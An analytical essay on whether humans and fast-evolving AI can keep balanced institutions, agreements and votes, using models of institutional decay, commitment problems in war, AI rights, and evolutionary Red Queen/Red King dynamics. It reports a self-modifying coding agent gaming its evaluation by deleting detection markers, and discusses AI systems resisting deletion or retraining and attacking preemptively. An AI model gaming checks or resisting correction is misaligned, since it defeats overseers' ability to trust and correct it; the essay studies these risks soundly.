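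Two parties that keep growing at different rates can't stay equally powerful. If they are equally strong today and one doubles its strength every year while the other stays the same, the first will be 32 times as strong after five years. But the faster-growing party may still be unable to dominate if it continues to need something that only the slower one can provide.

### Institutions that wear away their own support

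The economic historian Avner Greif and the political scientist David Laitin explain in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (2004) how an institution whose rules everyone prefers to keep can eventually collapse without an outside shock. The institution gradually changes what they call "quasi-parameters", conditions that people can treat as fixed when deciding whether to follow the rules today. An institution is self-reinforcing if these changes widen the range of circumstances in which people would keep its rules, and self-undermining if they narrow it. Behaviour stays the same until the undermining reaches a critical point, so people can keep the rules for decades before the institution suddenly breaks down.

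Medieval Genoa is one of their cases. Rival clans had fought over the city, and in the 1190s the Genoese began hiring an outsider, called the podestà, to govern for a year at a time with soldiers from elsewhere. The podestà had too few soldiers to seize Genoa but enough to decide a fight between clans, so no clan gained by starting one. The peace depended on the clans being evenly matched, which gave each a reason to keep arming, fortifying its houses and recruiting followers. Over several generations this made the clans more dangerous and the podestà's soldiers less decisive, and by the early fourteenth century Genoa was back in civil war. Venice's rules made it hard for any one family to capture the government, so families had less reason to arm, and the republic lasted until 1797.

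Greif and Laitin also discuss a French example from the political scientist Jonah Levy. As the French state took more control of the economy, it bypassed local business associations and eventually weakened them. When the left tried in the 1980s to revive the economy from the bottom up, it found no organised local businesses to work with. A ministry that had AI systems do its analysis for twenty years might have the same trouble if it wanted its staff to do the work again. Writers on AI call the general form of this worry gradual disempowerment.

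Genoa's podestà system took more than a century to break down. For AI, the corresponding quasi-parameter is how much AI systems depend on people, which AI progress could change within a few years.

### When does helping people pay?

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people, much as people depend on animals. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when that would be true if AI systems were subject to natural selection.

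Lo and Zhao's AI population consists of instances, each a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a reference model. Instances with the same inherited behaviour form a lineage, such as a family of models from one company. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting between three months and a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation. In each cycle, an instance either uses some of its resources to help people, leaving less for copying itself, or uses all of them for copying. Lo and Zhao call these behaviours "aligned" and "self-directed". Behaviour that leads to more copies becomes more common even if AI systems don't have the goal of copying themselves.

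An AI lineage that helps people uses its own resources to do so, while its competitors benefit just as much from a healthier human economy. Helping can still insure the lineage against failure if people mostly restore the instances that helped. Instances in a lineage share weights, data and infrastructure, so one fault or power shortage can disable all of them, and they may then need people to restore them.

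In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, a shared failure occurs in 5% of AI generations, and helping uses 10% of an instance's resources. In an ordinary generation, a self-directed instance leaves two successors and a helpful one leaves 1.8. After a failure, people restore only the helpful instances, and each leaves one successor. If failures struck instances separately, self-directed instances would average 1.90 successors and helpful ones 1.76, so the self-directed lineage would grow faster. Because failures strike the whole lineage together, a wholly self-directed lineage dies out at the first failure. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when half its instances are helpful. It leaves 5% fewer successors in an ordinary generation than a wholly self-directed lineage, but keeps half its instances after a failure.

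More generally, let p be the chance of a shared failure in each AI generation and c the cost of helping. Let s be people's accuracy, meaning that they restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Let a be the lineage's self-sufficiency, its capacity to restore itself as a fraction of what people can provide. If people offer repairs but no other rewards, selection favours a helpful share of

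p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is what an instance can get without helping, either because people restore it by mistake or because the lineage repairs itself. With failures in 2% of generations and a cost of 10%, the favoured shares are:

| People's accuracy | No self-sufficiency | 5% | 10% | 20% |
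|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 9% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the formula to zero gives the limits. With no self-sufficiency, people's accuracy has to exceed

((1 − p)c + p)/((1 − p)c + 2p)

which is about 86% here. With perfect accuracy, self-sufficiency has to stay below p/((1 − p)c), or about 20%. Selection therefore stops favouring help long before AI can do all its own repairs. People can improve matters by paying for help in ordinary times as well. If accurate rewards cover the whole cost of helping, selection favours a completely helpful lineage, however rare failures are.

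Several of these conditions behave like Greif and Laitin's quasi-parameters. A lineage can put resources into repairing itself, and once this protects it better than putting the same resources into helping, the favoured amount of help drops straight to zero. Even without self-repair, an AI population that succeeds and grows has to share a limited supply of human repairs, which reduces the reward for helping. People may also stop checking which systems helped, because checking takes effort and those who skip it can still get much of the benefit.

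AI may help people and still not help enough for them to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful AI activity speeds up human population growth and self-directed activity slows it, and both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant. If the two effects are equally strong and can increase without limit, more than half of AI activity has to be helpful, but the best entry in the table is 20%. If AI can also outgrow the human population without people repairing it, a helpful share below the required level eventually drives the human population to zero.

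Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 combinations of parameters, all with AI that couldn't repair itself, and selection favoured enough help in only 2.4% of them. They chose the ranges for illustration and warn against reading the figure as a probability. Nobody has good data on how often a whole lineage would fail at once. More favourable ranges for four of the parameters raised that share to 99.7%. With the original ranges, adding a reward worth 20% of an instance's ordinary yield raised it to 36.4%.

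AI's complete dependence on people protects them even when AI isn't helpful enough. As the human population shrinks, people can repair less, so each shared failure destroys more of the AI population. The harm from AI then recedes and the human population recovers. In one simulation, this produced repeated booms and collapses. The relationship is resilient in Holling's sense because neither population dies out in the run, but it never settles at an equilibrium.

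If AI can partly repair itself, luck may decide the outcome. Two simulations began with identical conditions, but the first human generation had five shared failures in one simulation and only one failure in the other. The five failures slowed the growth of the AI population while human repair capacity grew and made helping worthwhile, and people flourished. In the other simulation, AI became abundant too soon and people declined toward extinction. Helpfulness reached the required level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 random sequences.

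### How fast would AI behaviour adjust?

Most of Lo and Zhao's results on the two populations assume that AI behaviour moves immediately to whatever mixture grows fastest under current conditions. This is a form of timescale separation, in which AI behaviour settles before the human population changes much. They examine the assumption in an appendix and find that it holds up poorly.

A lineage that starts small needs time to overtake a rival, even if it grows faster. The expected number of generations this takes is at least log(1/z)/d, where z is its starting size relative to the rival's and d is its advantage in growth per generation. In the half-helpful example, the half-helpful lineage has an advantage of about 0.017 over a completely helpful one. If it started at a thousandth of its rival's size, it would need more than 400 generations, or about 200 years at two generations a year.

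Lo and Zhao also simulated what happens when people lose control over which AI systems companies can copy. Depending on the parameters, a population that had become helpful under human control took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations (roughly 300 to 1,100 years at two generations a year) to get close to its long-run mixture. The average helpful share over the first human generation was still at least 87%, though in one case its long-run level was 20%, below the third that people needed to survive. A survey taken twenty years after controls ended would have given people false confidence that the systems would stay helpful.

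AI behaviour can change quickly because developers retrain their models and some AI systems now help to improve themselves. If natural selection were the only force acting on it, AI behaviour would change more slowly than a legislature that took five years to pass a statute. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), compares three ways a population can adapt when its environment changes. Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth and better-adapted lineages spread. Under Lamarckian evolution, each generation also learns and passes on what it learned. Under agent-directed evolution, an AI agent also generates variants of itself and keeps the best one.

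In the main example, one individual in 10,000 already has the right behaviour when the environment changes. Learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation, and a single variant closes a random share of it, up to half. Darwinian evolution needs about 145 generations to eliminate 99% of the growth lost to bad adaptation. The Lamarckian kind needs 22, and the agent-directed kind needs only 6.2, or about three years at two generations a year. With ten variants per generation, agent-directed evolution still takes 3.9 generations, because no variant can close more than half the remaining gap.

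The speed helps only if the evaluator measures the right thing. Otherwise, generating more variants leads the agent to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its scores keep improving. Lo and Zhao cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. One agent earned a perfect score by deleting the markers that the evaluation used to detect made-up tool use. In the model, lineages with the right behaviour eventually outgrow the misdirected one. This takes longer when the wrong target is closer to the right one, because the difference in growth is smaller.

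Learning could therefore make AI behaviour adjust almost as fast as the main model assumes, but toward whatever developers measure, which need not be the mixture that grows fastest. A company could train its AI systems to be far more helpful than the 20% in the table. Competition would tend to reduce that helpfulness, over centuries if selection acted alone, or within a few years if companies began training AI systems to maximise their own spread. The best evidence for distinguishing these cases would be what companies train for, which the model leaves out.

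Lo and Zhao note that the maximum share of help, p/c, depends on the length of a cycle, so shorter AI generations could also lower it. If cycles became a quarter as long and failures came no more often per year, p would fall from 2% to about 0.5%. If helping still used a tenth of each cycle's resources, the maximum would fall from 20% to about 5%. The model probably understates how fast people can adjust. In the model, willingness to check AI behaviour is an inherited trait that spreads over human generations, but a real government could hire inspectors within a year or two.

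### A mutualism that can settle badly

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) begins from mutualism, the ecological term for a relationship that benefits both species. The model tracks the resources, trust and social legitimacy of people and AI systems, along with how far AI has developed. All of these change in the direction that most increases a single score, which rises with safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and AI development and falls with conflict.

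Chakraborty proves that if the forces limiting growth and conflict, including governance, outweigh the pull of mutual benefit, the system has one resting point and reaches it from any start. The relative speeds of people and AI don't affect where the system ends up, because each change raises a shared score, however fast the changes come. This result depends on two generous assumptions, that everybody's changes raise the same score and that nobody acts on old information. If governance responded after a delay, the overshooting from the shower equation could return.

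The simulations use a simpler model with four quantities: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. Chakraborty ran it from 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance. People and AI reached a good coexistence from 52.5% of them, AI came to dominate from 40.5%, and the remaining 7.0% ended in a lasting relationship of little benefit to either. The initial level of AI development mattered most, with most starting points leading to coexistence at low or moderate levels and to AI dominance at high levels. A system that met the theorem's condition could have only one resting point, so the simpler model evidently doesn't meet it. Because the starting points are an invented grid, the percentages don't estimate the odds for any real society.

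The two models conflict less than they seem to because they address different questions. Chakraborty holds constant how strongly people and AI benefit each other and asks where the relationship settles. Lo and Zhao ask whether the behaviour that produces the benefit would survive competition. A relationship could pass Chakraborty's test this year and fail it later if selection weakened the mutual benefit. Neither model predicts which partner would get the larger share of that benefit, which depends partly on who adapts more slowly.

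### Is a frozen balance worth having?

Chakraborty's simulations include a stable arrangement that few people would choose. Without governance, the system recovers quickly from shocks, but it returns to heavy conflict and AI domination. It scores 0.320 on a coexistence index, compared with 0.991 for the well-governed case. Excessive governance scores 0.352. It prevents domination completely, so it counts as a balance of power, but it also suppresses most of the benefit from AI and takes 85 time units to recover after a shock to governance. The well-governed case takes between four and about seven.

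Arrangements can also become harder to change as they get worse. Greif and Laitin give the example of state pensions. A successful pension system helps people live longer and gives them less reason to have children to support them in old age. This leaves fewer workers for each pensioner, which makes the system worse value, but a larger share of voters depends on it, so political support grows. A public service run by AI could become entrenched in the same way, by creating a large group of people who never learned to manage without it.

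Population growth is also a poor measure of whether a relationship is good. In Lo and Zhao's best outcome, both populations grow without limit. By that measure, chickens are among the most successful birds in history, since more than 20 billion are alive at any time because people depend on them for food. Their example makes Butler's comparison with animals less comforting than Butler seems to have intended.

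Some rules may still be worth freezing. A ban on AI systems copying themselves without permission, for example, might be worth keeping even if it became inefficient, because wrongly allowing such copying could be impossible to reverse. But a detailed division of powers fixed in 2026 would rest on guesses about when AI will gain certain abilities, and forecasters' dates for those abilities are twenty years apart. Protecting people's ability to revise the arrangement would be safer, and this requires skills as well as legal rights.

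Lo and Zhao show why those skills might disappear. They apply their insurance formula to people, who can either pay to stay capable without AI or save the cost and rely on it. Selection favours a certain share of people staying independent, equal to the chance of a serious AI failure in each human generation divided by the cost of staying independent. As AI becomes more reliable, that share falls, and people lose power to restrain AI. The hospital with the AI scheduler could avoid this by paying a few people to keep drawing up rotas by hand, but that would look like a waste of money on almost every day of the year.

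## Can agreements and votes hold when one party grows and changes quickly?

Suppose people and an AI system both expect the system to become much stronger over the next few years. Both would do better by agreeing now on the share each will have later than by fighting. But the system would have to keep the agreement after it had become strong enough to ignore it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a party cannot bind its future, stronger self to honour it. They developed the idea to explain wars between states, which have no court above them to enforce a promise.

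### Fighting now to avoid a worse peace

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why states fight at all. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some way to divide them that both prefer to fighting. One reason states may fight anyway is that power is shifting between them. The rising state would promise restraint, but once it is stronger it will demand more, and its rival will have to give in. Foreseeing this, the declining state may attack while its odds are still good, even if it never expects the rising state to attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

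Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders worried that as Russia's army grew, Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise that it wouldn't, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, but he does not think it caused the war by itself.

In a simple example, two parties divide a stake worth 1 in every period. Each values a share next period at 0.9 times the same share today, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If they go to war, the winner takes the whole stream and each side loses 1 from the fighting. The declining party would win today with probability 0.8, so war is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 to it.

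To keep the peace, the rising party can offer at most today's whole stake, which is 1. From the next period on, the declining party gets only what it could expect from fighting then. If q is its chance of winning next period, that is 10q − 1, which it values at 0.9 of the amount today. Peace is therefore worth

1 + 0.9(10q − 1) = 0.1 + 9q

This is less than 7 when q is below about 0.77. A party with an 80% chance of winning today therefore goes to war if it expects its chance to fall to 76%.

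The threshold is so close to 0.8 because the rising party can compensate the declining party only once, while the loss of power is permanent. War is worth the same to the declining party as receiving 0.7 in every period, so an offer of 1 today gives it 0.3 more than that for one period. Each percentage point of lost power reduces what it receives by 0.01 in every later period, a loss worth 0.09 today. The extra 0.3 therefore makes up for a fall of only 3.3 points. Multiplying the losses from war by five lowers the threshold only to 0.72, because a party that would lose more from war also gets worse terms later.

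The speed of the shift matters more than its size. If the declining party's chances of winning a fight fall from 80% to 50% in ten equal steps, the rising party can compensate it at every step and they stay at peace, but if the fall happens in one step, they fight.

These results assume that war settles the matter for good, that the rising party can offer no more than today's stake, and that the declining party later gets only its war value. *War as a Commitment Problem*, by the political scientist Robert Powell (2006), gives a more general condition by relaxing the last assumption and letting the rising party promise everything beyond what it could win by fighting. Bargaining then breaks down when the shift in power during one period is larger than what the two sides save by staying at peace. In the example, they save both sides' costs of war, and the threshold drops from 0.77 to about 0.57.

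A rising party can also offer more than what is at stake today by giving up some of its future strength. Fearon notes that it may want to do this because it can prevent an attack. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did.

The assumption that war is decisive looks weakest for AI. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account never explains how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the example, fighting solves it by removing the loser. But destroying a dangerous AI model would not destroy the knowledge of how to train another, so people might face the same choice again within months. An early attack would then be worth less than 7, and the case for waiting would be stronger.

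States competing over AI fit the original theory more closely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to them and argues that there is a significant risk of war shortly before one state develops superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. A government that expected its rival to develop superintelligence first would be the declining party.

### Can trade keep the peace?

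In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give the most detailed application to people and AI. They consider AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals conflict with people's. Under current law these systems are property, so a company can delete or retrain one that pursues the wrong goals, with the state's backing. This gives the AI system a reason to resist, and people a reason to strike before it can.

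Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with invented payoffs. If each side leaves the other alone, each gets 3,000. If one attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking yields more whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with a third of what they would have had at peace.

Salib and Goldstein argue that an obvious remedy, giving AI systems a right not to be deleted, is fragile because whatever the right gives to AI it takes from people. Suppose a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. People would have to hand over at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI system, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. No version of the right would then produce a peaceful outcome. AI systems would also doubt that people would respect the right for long,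 since people who expect AI to grow stronger have a reason to attack early.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as companies do. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after one side had won. But a court could enforce millions of small contracts in which, for example, an AI system invents a vaccine in return for computing time. A party that attacked would lose all its future trade. In one of their examples, a surprise attack gains a party 2,000 more than peace does, and each trade is worth 3 to each side, so the value of 667 trades would outweigh the gain from attacking.

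An example in Fearon's article could be an objection to Salib and Goldstein's argument. Two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them, because whoever is killed can't retaliate. Salib and Goldstein don't rely on retaliation, because in their argument the attacker is deterred by losing a customer. But this works only if the customer is worth more to the attacker alive than everything the attacker could seize.

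Adding trade to the earlier bargain shows when that is enough. Suppose trade raises the stake from 1 to 1.5 in every period of peace, and war ends trade. The declining party fights now if its chance of winning next period is below the value in the table.

| Who gets the surplus after the shift | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| The rising party | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| The declining party | 0.57 | 0.01 |

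Trade almost removes the reason for war if the declining party can count on the surplus, but it makes little difference if the rising party will take that surplus. Peace therefore depends on how the two sides will divide the surplus after the shift in power, and the rising party can't promise a particular division in advance.

Salib and Goldstein's illustration of the costs of war has the same difficulty. In it, war destroys a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40% of the original resources from fighting and prefers any peaceful split that gives it more. If AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, war is worth 72% to AI and 8% to people. Both sides would still prefer some peaceful split to war, but that split could leave people with little more than 8%. Contracts and property might formally survive the shift while the terms of every new contract,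 and the taxes on old property, became worse for people.

Salib and Goldstein observe that governments rarely tax foreign companies so heavily that their rights become worthless, because they would lose the trade. That protection lasts only while people have something to sell, which Salib and Goldstein expect to be true for a long time. Even an AI system that was better than people at everything might pay them to maintain its servers, if its own time was worth more on other work. Salib and Goldstein accept that an all-powerful AI system would not need to trade.

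Trade could also continue at wages people can't live on. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that if companies can keep adding AI workers, wages could fall toward the cost of running a machine, which may be too low to feed a person. People who owned land or shares would manage better, as long as their property rights held.

Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems some rights that people have. They oppose a right to self-improvement because a sudden jump in AI's power would change the payoffs and make people's promises less believable. They also oppose giving AI systems a right to copy themselves without oversight, or broad privacy rights that could hide new abilities. Limits like these slow the shift in power, and a slower shift kept the peace in the ten-step example. However, these limits apply to AI systems, not to the companies that replace their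 models every few months.

Paying AI systems in computing power creates another problem, because it makes them stronger. Fearon describes the same difficulty with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Salib and Goldstein propose making AI's rights conditional, so that an AI system would lose them if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite, that AI systems should have inalienable ownership of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computers they need. This would give AI systems more security, but people could never take back the weights and computers that make them strong.

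An AI system could have legal rights and still be subject to an emergency stop. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that courts already balance one party's rights against another's, and that existing law would allow an off-switch for AI systems with rights, subject to fair procedure. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that people can take an AI system offline temporarily without doing it permanent harm. A slow court could therefore pause a fast system first and hear its case afterwards. This would work only while the AI system was too weak to prevent the pause.

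All of these payoffs are invented, and treating "humans" and "AIs" as two single players leaves out most of politics. The models still show which promises would have to be believable. In Salib and Goldstein's final game, peace and mutual attack are both self-enforcing, so even a law that changed nobody's payoffs could help by signalling which of the two outcomes people intended.

### One vote for each mind

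Elections raise a different problem, because they count voters and AI systems can be copied. Shulman and Bostrom discuss digital minds, AI systems that might have experiences and desires and so deserve moral consideration. Whether any exist is disputed. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if some did and had equal political rights, they could be copied so easily that they would soon control the government, including its taxes and property laws.

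Suppose a country has 100 million human voters and one digital mind whose copies double in number every month. After 21 months there would be about 2.1 million copies, enough votes to overturn a 51% to 49% result. After 27 months there would be 134 million, more than the number of human voters. Both could happen within a single four-year term. A human population growing at 1% a year would need almost 1,900 years to double 27 times.

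The computers needed for this may not be far off. Stewart's upper bound of nearly two billion AI agents is about twice the electorate of India, the largest in the world. Those agents can't vote, but software has already overwhelmed a process in which the number of submissions mattered. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its internet rules and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student.

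Equal payments fail in the same way as equal votes. If every digital mind could claim a universal basic income, either the money would run out or the payment would fall below what a person needs to live.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively claim that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of minds. Their earlier paper suggests ways to do each. Anyone who copied themselves might have to share one vote with their copies. Creators might have to post a bond large enough to support the minds they made, or apply for a permit under a quota. Shulman and Bostrom think people would accept similar rules for themselves if they could have a baby every few minutes.

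Vote-sharing removes the reward for exact copying, since a million copies would have one vote among them. A developer could get around it by training a million slightly different minds with the same politics. The rule would therefore have to cover every mind that someone creates, but most creators would be companies, which have no vote to share. Their minds would get no vote at all. That sits badly with Bostrom and Shulman's principle that minds with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. (They do allow the law to treat such minds differently for strong practical reasons.)

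A quota is cruder but easier to enforce. If a country admitted a million digital voters and let their number grow by 10% a year, they would take about 48 years to match 100 million human voters, compared with 27 months in the unregulated case. The longer period would give a legislature many chances to change the rules.

Bostrom and Shulman also worry that upheavals would become more frequent. If digital minds lived and argued a hundred times faster than people, a society that had one revolution a century would have one a year, and a person would have to survive about eighty in a lifetime. They conclude that human security would require extremely stable institutions. They suggest a "treaty bot", an AI system that two distrustful parties build or inspect together to enforce their agreement. If it worked, it would give the parties the enforcer they lack and so solve the commitment problem.

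A treaty bot would have to be at least as capable as a person for many purposes. The less sophisticated party might miss a flaw that the more sophisticated one had hidden in it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less sophisticated party could design the bot and the other could inspect it, though the less sophisticated party may be unable to build a good enough one. If one party grows quickly, a bot that was secure when both sides approved it may not stay secure once that party is much more capable.

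One critic of the *Propositions* argues that they treat AI systems too much like people. For example, AI systems that a campaign trained to win votes for a candidate might keep posting for years after the candidate lost. In the critic's view, the main problem would be that somebody gave them a goal that nobody wants them to pursue any more, rather than whether they have a right to free speech. The critic also doubts that fair dealing will survive a large gap in power. People learned to repay favours among others of roughly equal strength but have mostly treated weaker animals badly, and they would be in the animals' position as AI grew stronger.

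This criticism most weakens safeguards that depend on gratitude or compensation. It matters less for quotas, which people would impose while they were still in charge. Shulman and Bostrom also propose creating a large majority of digital minds that want to protect people's rights and will design their successors to want the same. This proposal doesn't require people and AI systems to be equally strong, but it assumes that developers can reliably choose what an AI system wants. If they could, much of the conflict in Salib and Goldstein's model would not arise.

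### Who is bound when a model is replaced?

The states in Fearon's model keep the same motives and break promises only because their power has changed. An AI developer may change both at once, since each new AI model has different abilities and may have different aims. If a company replaces its AI model every four months, fifteen models in turn will have to carry out a five-year contract. The first may have agreed to it sincerely, but it cannot control the other fourteen.

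Copies of one model are the easier case. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies might share rights and responsibilities, much as we hold people responsible for what their earlier selves did. Punishing one copy may achieve little if it is willing to sacrifice itself for goals it shares with the others, so they suggest aiming penalties at those goals or at whoever created the group. This doesn't settle how far a newly trained model is bound by its predecessor's promises. *Against Coercion* leaves open the more basic question of how to tell one digital agent from another.

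Company law deals with a version of this problem. A company can sign a twenty-year lease and still owe the rent after every director and shareholder has changed, because the company itself is the party to the lease. The landlord knows where to send the claim, and a court can seize the company's assets. Owners sometimes try to escape the debt by moving the business into a new company, but courts in many places will hold the new company liable if it merely continues the old one. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* calls the kind of legal status a company has fictional legal personhood and contrasts it with legal identity, the non-fictional kind.

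*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a practical tool and suggests giving an AI system a "specific, addressable bundle of obligations". For a contract that has to outlast several models, the bundle could belong to a registered entity with its own money. Whichever model ran the entity would take on its debts, as a new chief executive does. The comparison is imperfect because a new chief executive can go to prison for fraud and usually shares most of society's norms. A court that relied only on seizing the entity's assets could not deter a model that didn't care whether the entity went bankrupt.

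Identifiers for AI agents solve a smaller part of the problem. *IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes attaching an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that others can look up information about it. A supplier could use the identifier to find out which model placed an order and who was running it. But the identifier wouldn't provide money to pay the bill or oblige the next model to accept the goods. A company registration number would have the same limits if there were no company law behind it.

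Some developers have made promises to their models. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, with limited exceptions. It also said it would interview each model before retirement and record its preferences about future models, but did not promise to act on them. Bostrom and Shulman had recommended storing enough information to reconstruct retired AI systems, and thought it might be reasonable to budget about 0.1% of the systems' running costs for this.

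Storing a model after shutdown could make shutdown less threatening to an AI system that cared about its future. In Salib and Goldstein's game, the victim of an attack gets nothing, whereas a stored model might one day run again. Storage also costs little, so a promise to provide it is more believable than most. But a stored model can't carry out a contract or restrain its successor, and Anthropic guarantees storage only for as long as the company exists.

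## Does the faster or the slower party get the better deal?

Even when people and AI systems both keep an agreement, one side may get most of the benefit. Biologists studying how speed affects this split in pairs of species have found that evolving faster than its partner helps a species when the two are in conflict but can hurt it when they cooperate.

The idea that speed wins conflicts came first. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. As Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) explain in *Running with the Red Queen*, species must keep evolving to survive their evolving enemies, yet on average they get no fitter. A parasite evolves a way past its host's defences, and the host evolves new ones. The parasite must then adapt again, and whichever side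 adapts faster is ahead more of the time.

Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, checked this in a model where one species gains exactly what the other loses. They found that every source of speed helped in the long run. A species did better if it had shorter generations, more mutations, a larger population or stronger selection. (Selection is stronger on rabbits than on foxes, for example, because a rabbit that loses a chase dies and a fox only misses a meal.)

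### Why a slow partner can win

Many relationships between species benefit both, but the species conflict over which contributes more. In *The Red King Effect* (2003), Bergstrom and Lachmann found that the slower-evolving partner in such a relationship can gain the larger share. The payoffs below come from Gokhale and Traulsen's *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (2012), which restates Bergstrom and Lachmann's model. Each side gains 2 if at least one is generous. Being generous lowers a side's payoff by 1, or by 0.5 if both are generous.

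| Own behaviour | Partner generous | Partner selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 1.5 | 1 |
| Selfish | 2 | 0 |

Each side does best by being selfish while the other is generous, but if both are selfish they get nothing. Let p be the share of the other species that is generous. A generous individual then averages 1.5p + (1 − p), and a selfish one averages 2p. These are equal when p is 2/3, which is called the mixed point. Selfish individuals do better above this point, and generous ones do better below it. In the end one species is entirely generous and gets 1, while the other is entirely selfish and gets 2.

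Suppose half of each species is generous at first. Generosity has the higher payoff, so it spreads in both species, and the faster one passes two-thirds generous first. Selfishness then becomes the better strategy in the slower species, which reverts to it and ends up with the payoff of 2. If 90% of each species is generous at first, selfishness spreads in both. The faster species drops below two-thirds generous first, and the slower one has to become generous.

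The faster side therefore does worse when both are giving way, but better when both are grabbing. With a mixed point of 2/3, both sides start by giving way in four-ninths of starting combinations and by grabbing in only one-ninth. In the rest, one species is already more generous, and speed makes no difference. If one species evolves eight times as fast as the other, the slower one wins from about 60% of starting combinations. This share can't rise above two-thirds, however large the difference in speed, so where the two sides start often matters more than how fast they change.

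Bergstrom and Lachmann describe slow evolution as tying a species' hands, which lets it commit to threats. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, compares this to the economist Thomas Schelling's advice for the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A slow species commits itself without planning to, by behaving the same way for long enough that the other species adjusts first.

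### When the faster partner gains

The Red King effect depends on k, the payoff each side gets when both give way, which is 1.5 in the table. The mixed point is 1/(3 − k), which is above one-half only if k is greater than 1. Veller and colleagues note that when k is below 1, Bergstrom and Lachmann's result reverses and the faster species gains.

Two companies might each want the other to adopt their data format. If each switches to the other's format, they still can't exchange data, so k is 0 and the mixed point is 1/3. The company that adapts faster is now more likely to get its own format adopted. People and AI companies might divide up many tasks or choose many standards under similar conditions, where neither side gains if both give way at once.

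Adding players can also reverse the effect. Gokhale and Traulsen extended the game to twenty players. One generous player is still enough to produce the benefit, and the generous players share the burden of producing it. With nineteen other players, somebody else will probably contribute, so selfishness is the better choice even when few are generous. The mixed point falls to 0.063, and the faster species wins from most starting combinations. When the difference in speed is very large, the share of starting combinations from which the slower species wins equals the mixed point, so it drops from 67% to about 6%.

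Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, studied the effect of an extra reward for cooperation. In their multiplayer game, a species that evolved eight times as fast as its partner gained more when there was no reward. Raising the reward moved the mixed point up, because generosity was beneficial even when many others were already generous. Once the reward passed a threshold, the slower species gained more. Rewarding AI systems for being helpful might therefore improve people's bargaining position as well as encourage help.

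Gao and colleagues also found that a single slow host can do well when it deals with many fast partners, as a fig tree does with its wasps. When many hosts deal with many partners, as plants do with the fungi on their roots, the fast side can gain. A single regulator facing many AI companies is more like the fig tree, while dozens of agencies each facing the same companies are more like the plants. The comparison is loose, but it gives slow institutions a reason to bargain together.

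All these results describe populations so large that chance has no effect, and once the populations settle, they never change again. Veller and colleagues added chance and occasional mutations, which let a settled pair of species switch to the other arrangement. In populations of 50 with k at 1.5, the slower species did better over the first 50 generations, as Bergstrom and Lachmann had found. In the long run, the faster species did better if the slower one was slow because of weaker selection or a smaller population. With k at 0.5, both results were the opposite.

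Shorter generations made almost no difference in the long run. A species with short generations is quicker both to reach an agreement and to drift out of one. The long run in these simulations began after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations, which is 500 to 5,000 years at two AI generations a year. For people and AI, the short-run results are therefore more relevant to whether companies gain by replacing AI models often.

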